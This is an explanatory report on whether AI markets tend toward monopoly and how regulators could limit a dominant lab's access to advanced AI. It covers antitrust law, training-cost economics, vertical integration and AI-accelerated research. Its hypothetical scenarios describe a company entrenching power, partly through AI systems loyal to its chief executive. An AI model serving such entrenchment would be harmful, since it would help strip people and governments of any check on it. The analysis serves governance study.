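# Dangerous AI Monopolies and Whether Regulators Can Limit Their Access to Advanced AI

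## What a dangerous AI monopoly is and what limiting its access could mean

An AI monopoly is a company that faces little effective competition in building or selling advanced artificial intelligence. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at any given time. Only a few companies or divisions of companies, called labs, can build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

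Much of the worry about dominant AI labs is the usual worry about monopolies, that prices will rise and products will get worse. Some AI governance researchers have a larger worry, that a lab far enough ahead might turn its lead into lasting control over an economy or a government, possibly without breaking any competition law. This raises the questions of which features of a company make that outcome likely, and whether a regulator could prevent it by denying or limiting the company's access to advanced AI. Competition law is the natural place to start because it already deals with monopolies.

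### Monopoly in economics and in law

American courts can treat a firm as a monopolist even if it is not the only seller in its market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, uses the term for any firm with significant and durable market power, meaning a long-term ability to raise prices or keep competitors out. Courts seldom find such power in a firm with less than half of the sales in its market, and some have required a much higher share. They are also unlikely to find lasting market power if new firms could enter the market and constrain the leader. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) also treat a firm as having market power if it can profitably let quality, variety or innovation fall below the competitive level.

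Some monopolies arise without any wrongdoing. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) whenever two firms split Q between them. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a single factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Nobody builds a second one, because competition would push the price of a ball down to the cost of making one more, and neither owner would earn back the cost of the plant.

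Goldstein and Salib think AI is less similar than it looks, because a rival can train a model about as good for far less if it waits six months or so. If they are right, an AI monopoly is much less likely than it would be if every company had to pay the full cost of training. Suppose that cost is $10 billion, and that answering every question the world puts to the model costs another $2 billion. One company could serve everybody for $12 billion, while two companies that each paid the full training cost and shared the questions would spend $22 billion.

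Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* explains that "monopoly" describes a market and that the offence is "monopolization", which Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids. Under the Supreme Court's test from the 1966 Grinnell case, a company commits the offence if it has monopoly power and acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The FTC gives the example of Microsoft, whose monopoly in operating systems for personal computers was not itself illegal. Microsoft broke the law by protecting that monopoly, using methods that included shipping its own browser with every copy of Windows and making it technically difficult to use a different one.

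The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report that the department withdrew in 2009 but that is still useful for its case history, quotes Judge Hand's opinion in the older Alcoa case. Hand allowed that a company may have had monopoly "thrust upon it", for instance where a market has room for only one profitable firm, and added that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". That precedent would strongly favor a lab that ended up alone because AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. The lab could also charge what it liked, since the FTC's *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct* treat "high prices" as legal. Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolize, but only those that involve anticompetitive conduct.

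European Union law also lets companies become dominant on their merits, but it holds them to a higher standard once they are. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to abuse that position. The European Commission defines dominance as economic strength that lets a company behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. A market share of 50% or more, if it lasts, is normally enough evidence of dominance. The Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%, but may still find it where customers generally depend on the company. A high share is weaker evidence in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, such as AI, because it may not last.

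Under Article 102, a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) lists two possible abuses that matter for AI: charging excessive prices, which American law permits, and refusing to supply an input that others need to compete in a neighbouring market. Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover. Still, neither Section 2 nor Article 102 lets a regulator act against a lab merely because it is far ahead.

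### From market share to power over people

Competition law deals with a company's position in a market. A company can dominate a market without having much power over people, and it can have power over people without dominating a market. The owner of the only ping-pong ball factory would have a monopoly but very little power over anyone who does not play table tennis. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and razor-thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful".

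How dangerous an AI monopoly is depends a good deal on what its product can do and how many people its owner needs to do it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. A leader who needs that many people has to keep them at least somewhat convinced that the work is acceptable. A company with capable enough AI could do work on that scale with a small staff, so it would have far fewer people to convince.

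For the outcome to be avoided, the most usable definition comes from two researchers, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Their definition of extreme concentration has three parts:

- Acquisition: AI enables one actor, or a small group, to gain power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
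- Disempowerment: the actor has enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and uses it to do so.
- Entrenchment: the result is "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells AI models to businesses. Its models are the best available, it has 70% of sales in America and Europe, and it raises its prices by a third. Larkfield is an ordinary monopoly. American courts would leave the price alone, and the European Commission might call it excessive. Larkfield has begun to acquire power through AI, but its customers have only lost money. They can still vote for politicians Larkfield opposes, and they can switch to a rival if one catches up.

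Now suppose Larkfield stops releasing its best models and keeps them for its own research, where each one helps build the next. After a while, its customers are buying models two years behind the ones its staff use. Larkfield's power has grown a great deal, but sales figures would not show this because its market share has not changed.

Disempowerment begins when the company uses this advantage to take away other people's ability to refuse. Suppose tax offices, hospitals and police forces run on Larkfield's models, and the company tells ministers it would have to withdraw them if a certain bill passed. Ministers drop the bill, and nobody drafts another. Meanwhile, automation has made strike threats ineffective for most workers. A few years of this in one country would be very bad but probably wouldn't meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, because they mean the disempowerment of most people in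 the world.

The last step is entrenchment. Normally a government can switch suppliers, voters can replace the government, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Larkfield is entrenched once no other supplier is worth switching to, officials cannot check its advice without using its models, and AI systems loyal to the chief executive have replaced the managers who might have objected.

An ordinary monopoly stops early in acquisition. Antitrust law may call it "durable", but that means only that rivals cannot compete it away. A court can still restrain the company or break it up, which no court or parliament can do after entrenchment. A regulator who waits until all three parts are in place is therefore by definition too late, but one who acts at the start will be acting against a company that has so far only made a better product.

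80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a scenario in which the chance to act passes almost unnoticed. The president of the United States proposes to block a merger that would give one company, Apex AI, control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems. A government council whose systems run on Apex's technology forecasts economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails.

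Larkfield and Apex are fictional, and although the paths they describe are coherent, that doesn't show anyone is likely to take them. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. AI that improves AI might speed up progress only briefly, so that slower companies catch up, or continued competition might keep very good models available to everyone. Companies also still have far to grow, since by its count none today earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Stead and Hobbs's definition also gives no measure of how severe disempowerment has to be, so people who fully accept it could disagree about whether a given company meets it.

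### Five things a regulator could limit

"Access to advanced AI" covers at least five different things, and a rule that limits one of them may leave the rest untouched.

A regulator could stop a company from owning AI developers or investing in them, and merger law already offers a tool for this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the ban on anticompetitive mergers as one of the three main prohibitions of American antitrust law, along with those on anticompetitive agreements and monopolization. Limiting ownership suits cases where a rich company tries to buy its way into AI, but it doesn't restrict a lab that trains its own models.

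Limits on buying compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models, reach further because every lab needs compute. A government also has few suppliers to watch. ASML has what Felstead calls a "near-total monopoly" over extreme ultraviolet lithography, an essential step in making advanced chips, and Stead and Hobbs put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. But a company banned from buying compute could still use the chips it already owns, and it could rent other companies' chips unless the ban also covered renting.

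Other rules limit the markets in which a company may sell. A line-of-business restriction legally bars a company from selling in a named market. Structural separation bars a firm that controls an essential input from competing in markets that depend on it, or allows it to do so only through a separate company. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes the sort of conflict that separation would address, in which a cloud company with its own models and applications could favour them over those of competitors. Both rules reduce a company's revenue and its leverage over others, but not its technical capability. For example, a lab barred from selling legal advice would still have the model that could give it.

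Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, often before or without releasing it. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already do this with some models. A regulator could restrict what companies use these models for, or for how long. In Larkfield's case, this limit would have mattered most. It is probably also the hardest to enforce, because there is no sale, shipment or merger for an outsider to notice.

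The remaining target is exclusive access, where only one company, or a few people in it, can use an AI capability. Denying access does little to solve this. To end exclusivity while keeping the capability in use, a regulator has to make the company share it by selling access to anyone, licensing the model to rivals, or publishing its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. This is the opposite of denying access, and the two policies can conflict. For example, a ban on selling Larkfield's best model would make that model more exclusive.

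American law seldom requires a company to share what it has with rivals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* in the Trinko case, which concerned rivals' access to Verizon's telephone network, accepted a duty to assist rivals only "in limited circumstances". According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale (2004), the Supreme Court warned in its decision that forced sharing could weaken the incentive to invest for both the monopolist and its rivals, make collusion easier, and turn courts into central planners. EU law gives regulators more scope to require sharing, since refusing to supply an indispensable input can be an abuse. Unlike sharing a telephone network, sharing an AI capability that is dangerous in itself, such as great skill at breaking into computer systems, increases the number of people who can misuse it.

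### Candidate risk factors and four questions

Some companies are presumably likelier than others to go the way of Larkfield. Five features are candidates for risk factors:

- a capability lead over rivals
- control of inputs and distribution
- few people able to overrule the leaders
- political influence, which market power can pay for and which can protect market power in return
- government dependence on the firm

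Whether any of them deserves the name is a matter for evidence, and the evidence is scattered across very different cases, some of them older than modern AI. Four questions make it possible to compare a telephone company with a lab:

1. Where does the company's power come from?
2. Who can check it? A body counts only if it could overrule the company's leaders in practice as well as on paper.
3. Which kind of access did someone limit, or propose to limit?
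4. Did the limit hold?

Judging whether a limit worked takes the most care, because a company can obey the rule and still get what it wanted. For example, a company that is barred from buying a lab can hire all of the lab's researchers instead.

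## The market for frontier models: does it tend towards monopoly?

In 2023 OpenAI looked as if it might monopolise the market for frontier models. GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model on sale, and *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. But by November 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of the same paper, counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4 and described the competition as fierce.

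They still thought the market could tip towards one or a few suppliers later. Digital platforms went through years of costly rivalry before a few dominated, and some of the same forces are present in AI: training costs that favour large companies, user data that gives the most popular products an advantage, scarce chips and engineers, and owners who control neighbouring markets. Goldstein and Salib reject the natural monopoly argument. They respond mainly to two law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose case they treat as typical of a wider literature that includes Korinek and Vipra.

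### Training costs and the size of the market

A company pays to train a model once, and each answer then costs it little, so its average cost per answer falls as it serves more people. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can do many jobs, from copyediting to health advice, which favours a single large supplier over several specialised ones. The cost of training also keeps growing. By one estimate they cite, spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If the cost of staying at the frontier keeps tripling and the market grows more slowly, the market can support fewer companies each year. They say the market might grow just as fast, but don't predict whether it will.

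Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs look large only in isolation and should be compared with the size of the market. By the figures they collect, training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion and answering ChatGPT's users perhaps $5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. After the cost of answering users, that would leave roughly $8 billion, enough for eight such training runs.

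This is the right comparison in principle, but $1 billion probably underestimates the cost of competing. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training costs usually leave out the trial runs that precede the final one. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier labs lose money and attribute the losses to spending on research and growth. But a lab that stopped this spending would soon be selling an outdated model, so much of it is arguably a fixed cost of being in the business.

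The sums have also grown since then. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. *The finances of AI*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front.

Costs on this scale keep out nearly everyone, but so far a few newcomers have still caught up with the leaders. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the research lead, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it had a model in the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that newcomers could contest the market if they were "willing to spend the requisite amounts". How long newcomers can do so depends on whether investors and customers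 keep covering the costs.

### An example with one supplier, three suppliers and late followers

Suppose again that training a frontier model costs $10 billion. Over the model's lifetime people ask it a trillion questions, and each one costs 0.2 cents to answer, or $2 billion in all. (These numbers are invented.) If n companies train equally good models at the same time and share the questions between them, then

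average cost per question = 0.2 cents + n × ($10 billion ÷ 1 trillion)

This comes to 1.2 cents with one supplier and 3.2 cents with three. The whole difference is $20 billion of duplicated training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve. At that rate, if the second and third companies wait a year and chip prices stay the same, each pays about $1.7 billion for a model as good as the leader's.

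| Suppliers | Training | Answering | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $10 billion | $2 billion | 1.2 cents |
| Three, all training at once | $30 billion | $2 billion | 3.2 cents |
| One leader and two followers a year later | $13.3 billion | $2 billion | 1.5 cents |

The last arrangement still costs more than a single supplier would, so this model remains a natural monopoly by the strict definition. But the waste falls from $20 billion to $3.3 billion, and customers might gladly pay an extra 0.3 cents to have a choice of supplier. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a second line would still have been wasteful, but the waste would soon have been too small to matter.

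With a third of the questions, the follower has to charge 0.7 cents to break even. The leader has already spent its $10 billion and gains from any price above 0.2 cents, so it could start a price war that the follower would lose. Followers have entered despite that threat, and some of them don't need to recover their training costs by selling the model. Meta, for example, makes its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away.

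A year is also long enough for the leader to develop its next model. If frontier spending triples, that model costs $30 billion, and the followers have only matched the previous one. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls while the cost of reaching the frontier rises. To some extent, each side of the dispute is describing one of these trends.

### How far to trust the sixfold figure

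To make their estimate, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They then used families of Llama models that shared a training method but differed in compute to measure how much capability rises with compute. In their equation C = k log F + b, C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of the methods. Since b rises by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

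Only three model families had enough data, and their estimates ranged from no improvement (a factor of 1) to 50-fold a year. In the example, a follower's bill could therefore range from the full $10 billion down to $200 million. Most other estimates are below sixfold a year. Goldstein and Salib rely on an older finding that costs halve every eight months, which would put the bill at about $3.5 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year.

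The Chinese company DeepSeek, the best-known follower, fits the sixfold figure surprisingly well. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. About 21 months later, DeepSeek released V3, a better model, and put its training cost at just over $5 million. Sixfold annual progress would cut costs by a factor of 23 over 21 months, bringing GPT-4's down to a little over $4 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

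A more serious problem is that the discount may not be the same for everyone. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods help equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale, so developers near the compute frontier benefit much more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year, was independent of scale. A follower with $1.7 billion to spend would probably get a good part of the larger discount, but a university or a start-up with $10 million might get very little of it.

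Followers also need to learn the leader's methods or find equally good ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with modest budgets catch up, and assumes that improvements reach the whole field. It acknowledges that a lab could slow this considerably by keeping its innovations secret, but argues that smaller developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress was shared. That may be too late for a regulator worried about what a lab might do with a lead of several years.

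Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, not of training one, so dividing the follower's $10 billion by 13 instead of six would understate the cost of entry by more than half.

The cost of using a model can fall for reasons that don't help a company train a rival. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes estimates of the yearly fall that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and lower margins. Developers can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, which lowers the price for users but raises the cost of entry. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an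 estimate that, after accounting for better hardware, better algorithms cut the price of using open-weight models only about 3.2-fold a year.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

In November 2026 no company was clearly ahead. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third on its own index, and found that Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Two years earlier, Anthropic had been fourth in Korinek and Vipra's table of leading labs, behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

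Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, were some months behind the frontier. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the strongest in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability.

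A natural monopoly should not look like this after three years of rapidly rising training costs. Prices don't look like a monopolist's either. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process), an eighth of the price Goldstein and Salib give for o3, its less capable predecessor. Korinek and Vipra had already found in 2024 that prices were close to the cost of answering queries alone.

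Companies whose models score similarly on benchmarks can still have very different market shares. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, counting both its own products and Microsoft's. A year later, its rivals had nearly caught up on quality, but OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue. Only three companies compete at the very top. That can be enough to keep prices down, but the failure or sale of one would change the market a great deal.

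*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on what it takes to be one of the three. It applies a regression to the training compute and scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and techniques particular to one developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain from better methods.

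Below the frontier, techniques mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, and some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small ones. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to stay dominant unless it has better access to compute than its rivals. These findings support Goldstein and Salib's view of followers and Korinek and Vipra's view of the frontier. However, the data stop in March 2025, so they describe an older market than today's. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, which probably misses much of the trial-and-error training that labs have since come to rely on.

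Goldstein and Salib would leave this market alone even if it were somewhat concentrated. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep them improving but not so much that they can't profit from a discovery. A market with a few leaders and close followers would be near that point, because each new model earns its maker a few months of high profits and then has to be replaced. This is a persuasive argument against price controls, but it does less to address concerns about what the leaders could do with their models. Goldstein and Salib themselves favour public oversight of AI's risks to society by other means.

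### User data, engineers and habit

The argument from user data is the weakest part of the case for concentration. In theory, a popular chatbot collects more conversations, its owner uses them to train a better model, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that labs now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A lab needs well-built practice problems for this more than it needs customers. Training too closely on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

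Korinek and Vipra largely agree. They call user data a real advantage but not the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging company can even gain ground if extra data loses its value quickly enough. User data could matter more if models have to learn on the job. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning electrical work by directing a human electrician over video. Companies with many such arrangements would see successes and failures that their rivals wouldn't.

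Private archives are a stronger advantage than chat logs. Google has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has the posts on X. In one survey, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, so a newcomer can't freely collect what earlier labs did. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the market for training data out of their analysis, so this point goes largely unanswered.

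Engineers are scarce too, and the best of them like to work where there is plenty of compute and other good engineers, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Goldstein and Salib themselves mention reports that Meta offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A small company would struggle to pay that much. Unlike chips and data centres, though, engineers can leave to start a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

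Korinek and Vipra expect customers' habits to protect whichever company is already popular. Goldstein and Salib think differences in taste will keep several companies in business, since some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's and would pay for both. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about followers, who are a threat only if customers regard a cheaper model as a good substitute. A company whose customers are attached to its product has some freedom to raise the price.

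### Chips, cloud computing and WhatsApp

The market for models depends on the markets for chips and cloud computing, which are much closer to monopoly. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of sales of graphics processors for data centres in early 2024. That figure excludes the TPU, the chip that Google designs for itself, and Amazon and Microsoft were also developing their own chips. Goldstein and Salib accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, but they take no position on whether this will last.

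Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and also sell their own AI products. Vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of production, can lower prices because fewer companies add a margin. But it also creates the conflict of interest that structural separation is meant to prevent. OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft made Microsoft its only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this to "strangle" OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models. Google invested in Anthropic and supplied it with cloud services while competing with it.

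Some of these ties escape ordinary merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Inflection lost most of what made it a competitor, even though Microsoft hadn't bought it. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

Goldstein and Salib set vertical integration aside in a footnote for clarity, and argue that its effects are hard to predict. Google's chips, for instance, gave Nvidia a competitor. The example is fair, but leaving out vertical integration means their conclusion covers only models. One company could still control which models people get to use, even if the market had several excellent ones.

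Meta tried something similar with WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the terms on which businesses can connect to WhatsApp to exclude, from 15 January 2026, companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but people could no longer talk to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the app. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available. Meta argued that chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that people could reach these chatbots in many other ways.

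Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy until it reached a decision. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month, and in February 2026 told Meta that it intended to impose a temporary order as well. In March Meta offered to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months, in return for a fee on messages.

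The regulators here were working to open access, and they got results within months, which is quick for competition law. The result was only partial, because a rival that pays for each message has a cost that Meta AI doesn't, and that cost grows as people use the rival more. WhatsApp is also not the only way to reach people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so OpenAI could survive without WhatsApp. A new company with an equally good model and no audience would find the loss much harder to make up, and cheap training would do little to help.

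### Four possible markets, and what a bust would do

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, starts from the view that the structure of the market is still unsettled. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, reduces the uncertainty to how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Together these give four scenarios:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well |
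|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications, and companies that control distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general purposes | Low | Companies with private data and close ties to one industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and large technology companies |

Korinek and Vipra's fears apply mostly to Big AI. The cheap followers that Goldstein and Salib describe would lead to Generic AI, while the differences in taste they describe would tend to lead to Specialized Frontiers. In late 2026, the market at the frontier looks most like Brent Crude AI (named after the crude oil), because the leading models are close in quality and enormously expensive to make. A few months behind the frontier, the market looks more like Generic AI.

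None of the four scenarios has a single company selling all the models. Even Big AI is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. But Gahntz sees a risk of excessive concentration in every scenario, at different points in the supply chain, and expects chip and compute providers to do well in all of them. A regulator who watched only the market for models could miss power building up elsewhere in the supply chain.

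Gahntz also argues that only Big AI would justify investors' valuations of frontier labs. In any of the other scenarios, many of those investors will lose money. This matters for competition because labs that run at a loss need new investment to keep going. Goldstein and Salib's examples of successful entry, including OpenAI and Anthropic, all depended on such investment.

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could come out of a crash larger by taking over weaker rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act beforehand. After the panic of 1893, many American railroads went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into a few large systems. In AI, the likely buyers would be companies with profits from other businesses. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that the big cloud companies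 can absorb short-term losses on AI and also earn money from the computing power other developers rent.

The market could become concentrated even if it isn't a natural monopoly. If nobody would lend to the smaller labs, the number of labs could shrink even if the cost of training kept falling sixfold a year. Regulators would also be in a weak position to object. American courts are readier to allow a merger when the company for sale would otherwise fail, and a buyer could avoid a merger by hiring the company's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

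Past infrastructure booms left behind something useful for others to build on. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this one is unlikely to spread its benefits as widely, because the conditions that helped in earlier cycles are missing. It names open-weight models as a possible exception. Once a lab has published a model's parameters, they remain available even if the lab goes bankrupt, and a later entrant could build on them instead of starting from nothing. But anyone running a large model would probably still rent the computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

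## A leading lab that automates its own research

When every lab improves at about the same speed, falling a few months behind isn't a disaster. xAI started years late and still caught up. That could change once AI does most of the labs' research, because better AI would speed up the research that produces the next improvement. If this feedback loop is strong, a lab could turn a small lead into a very large one before its rivals could respond.

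The loop would start when a lab trains a model that can do much of what its researchers do, such as proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting experiments. The lab would run thousands of copies day and night. They would find better training methods, so the next model would arrive sooner and be a better researcher. Rivals would have to wait until their own models were this capable, unless the leader sold them its model. The leader would have a clear reason not to, since selling it would help them catch up.

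### How a three-month lead could become thirty months

Suppose two labs progress at the same speed and the leader is three months ahead. Call the progress either lab makes in a month with human researchers a "normal month". As long as neither speeds up, the gap stays at three normal months.

Suppose the leader's models become good enough to make its progress ten times faster, while the follower is still three months away from having models as good. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace, so the gap has grown from three months to two and a half years.

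If the follower's progress then becomes ten times faster too, the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink. The follower is still three months behind in calendar time, because it can do what the leader could do three months ago, but the leader has since done two and a half years' worth of work at the old pace.

Copying the leader would help the follower more. If d is the number of months for which only the leader has the faster research, then

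gap in normal months = 3 + 9d

because the leader gains nine normal months on the follower for every month it has the speed-up to itself. The table shows the gap in normal months in six cases, all with invented numbers.

| What happens | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab speeds up | 3 | 3 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 30 | 111 |
| The follower speeds up three months after the leader | 30 | 30 |
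| The follower gets the leader's model after one month | 12 | 12 |
| The follower gets the leader's model at once | 3 | 3 |
| The follower speeds up three months after the leader, but each speed-up lasts only six months | 30 | 3 |

In the last case, the feedback loop weakens and progress slows. When two labs follow the same path three months apart, the gap between them is the progress the leader made in its latest three months, so the gap shrinks again once the leader slows down. The leader would have an unusual advantage for about nine months and then lose it, unless it had used that time to gain something more permanent.

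The example assumes the speed-up arrives all at once. A gradual speed-up would end with nearly the same gap, but rivals and governments would have more time to notice.

A tenfold speedup would also weaken Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers who copy cheaply keep leaders in check. Those followers copy a leader after about six months, in which time a lab working at ten times normal speed would make five years of normal progress. Followers would have better AI to help them copy, so the delay might shrink, but it would have to fall to about 18 days to leave them no further behind than they are now.

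### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

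The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

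METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. In October 2026, Anthropic still needed its human researchers because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

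Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but it points to a lasting problem for regulators, because the details that would show the public how far ahead a lab is would also help its rivals catch up.

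METR was also there at Anthropic's invitation. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in this position can warn the public but can't overrule the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

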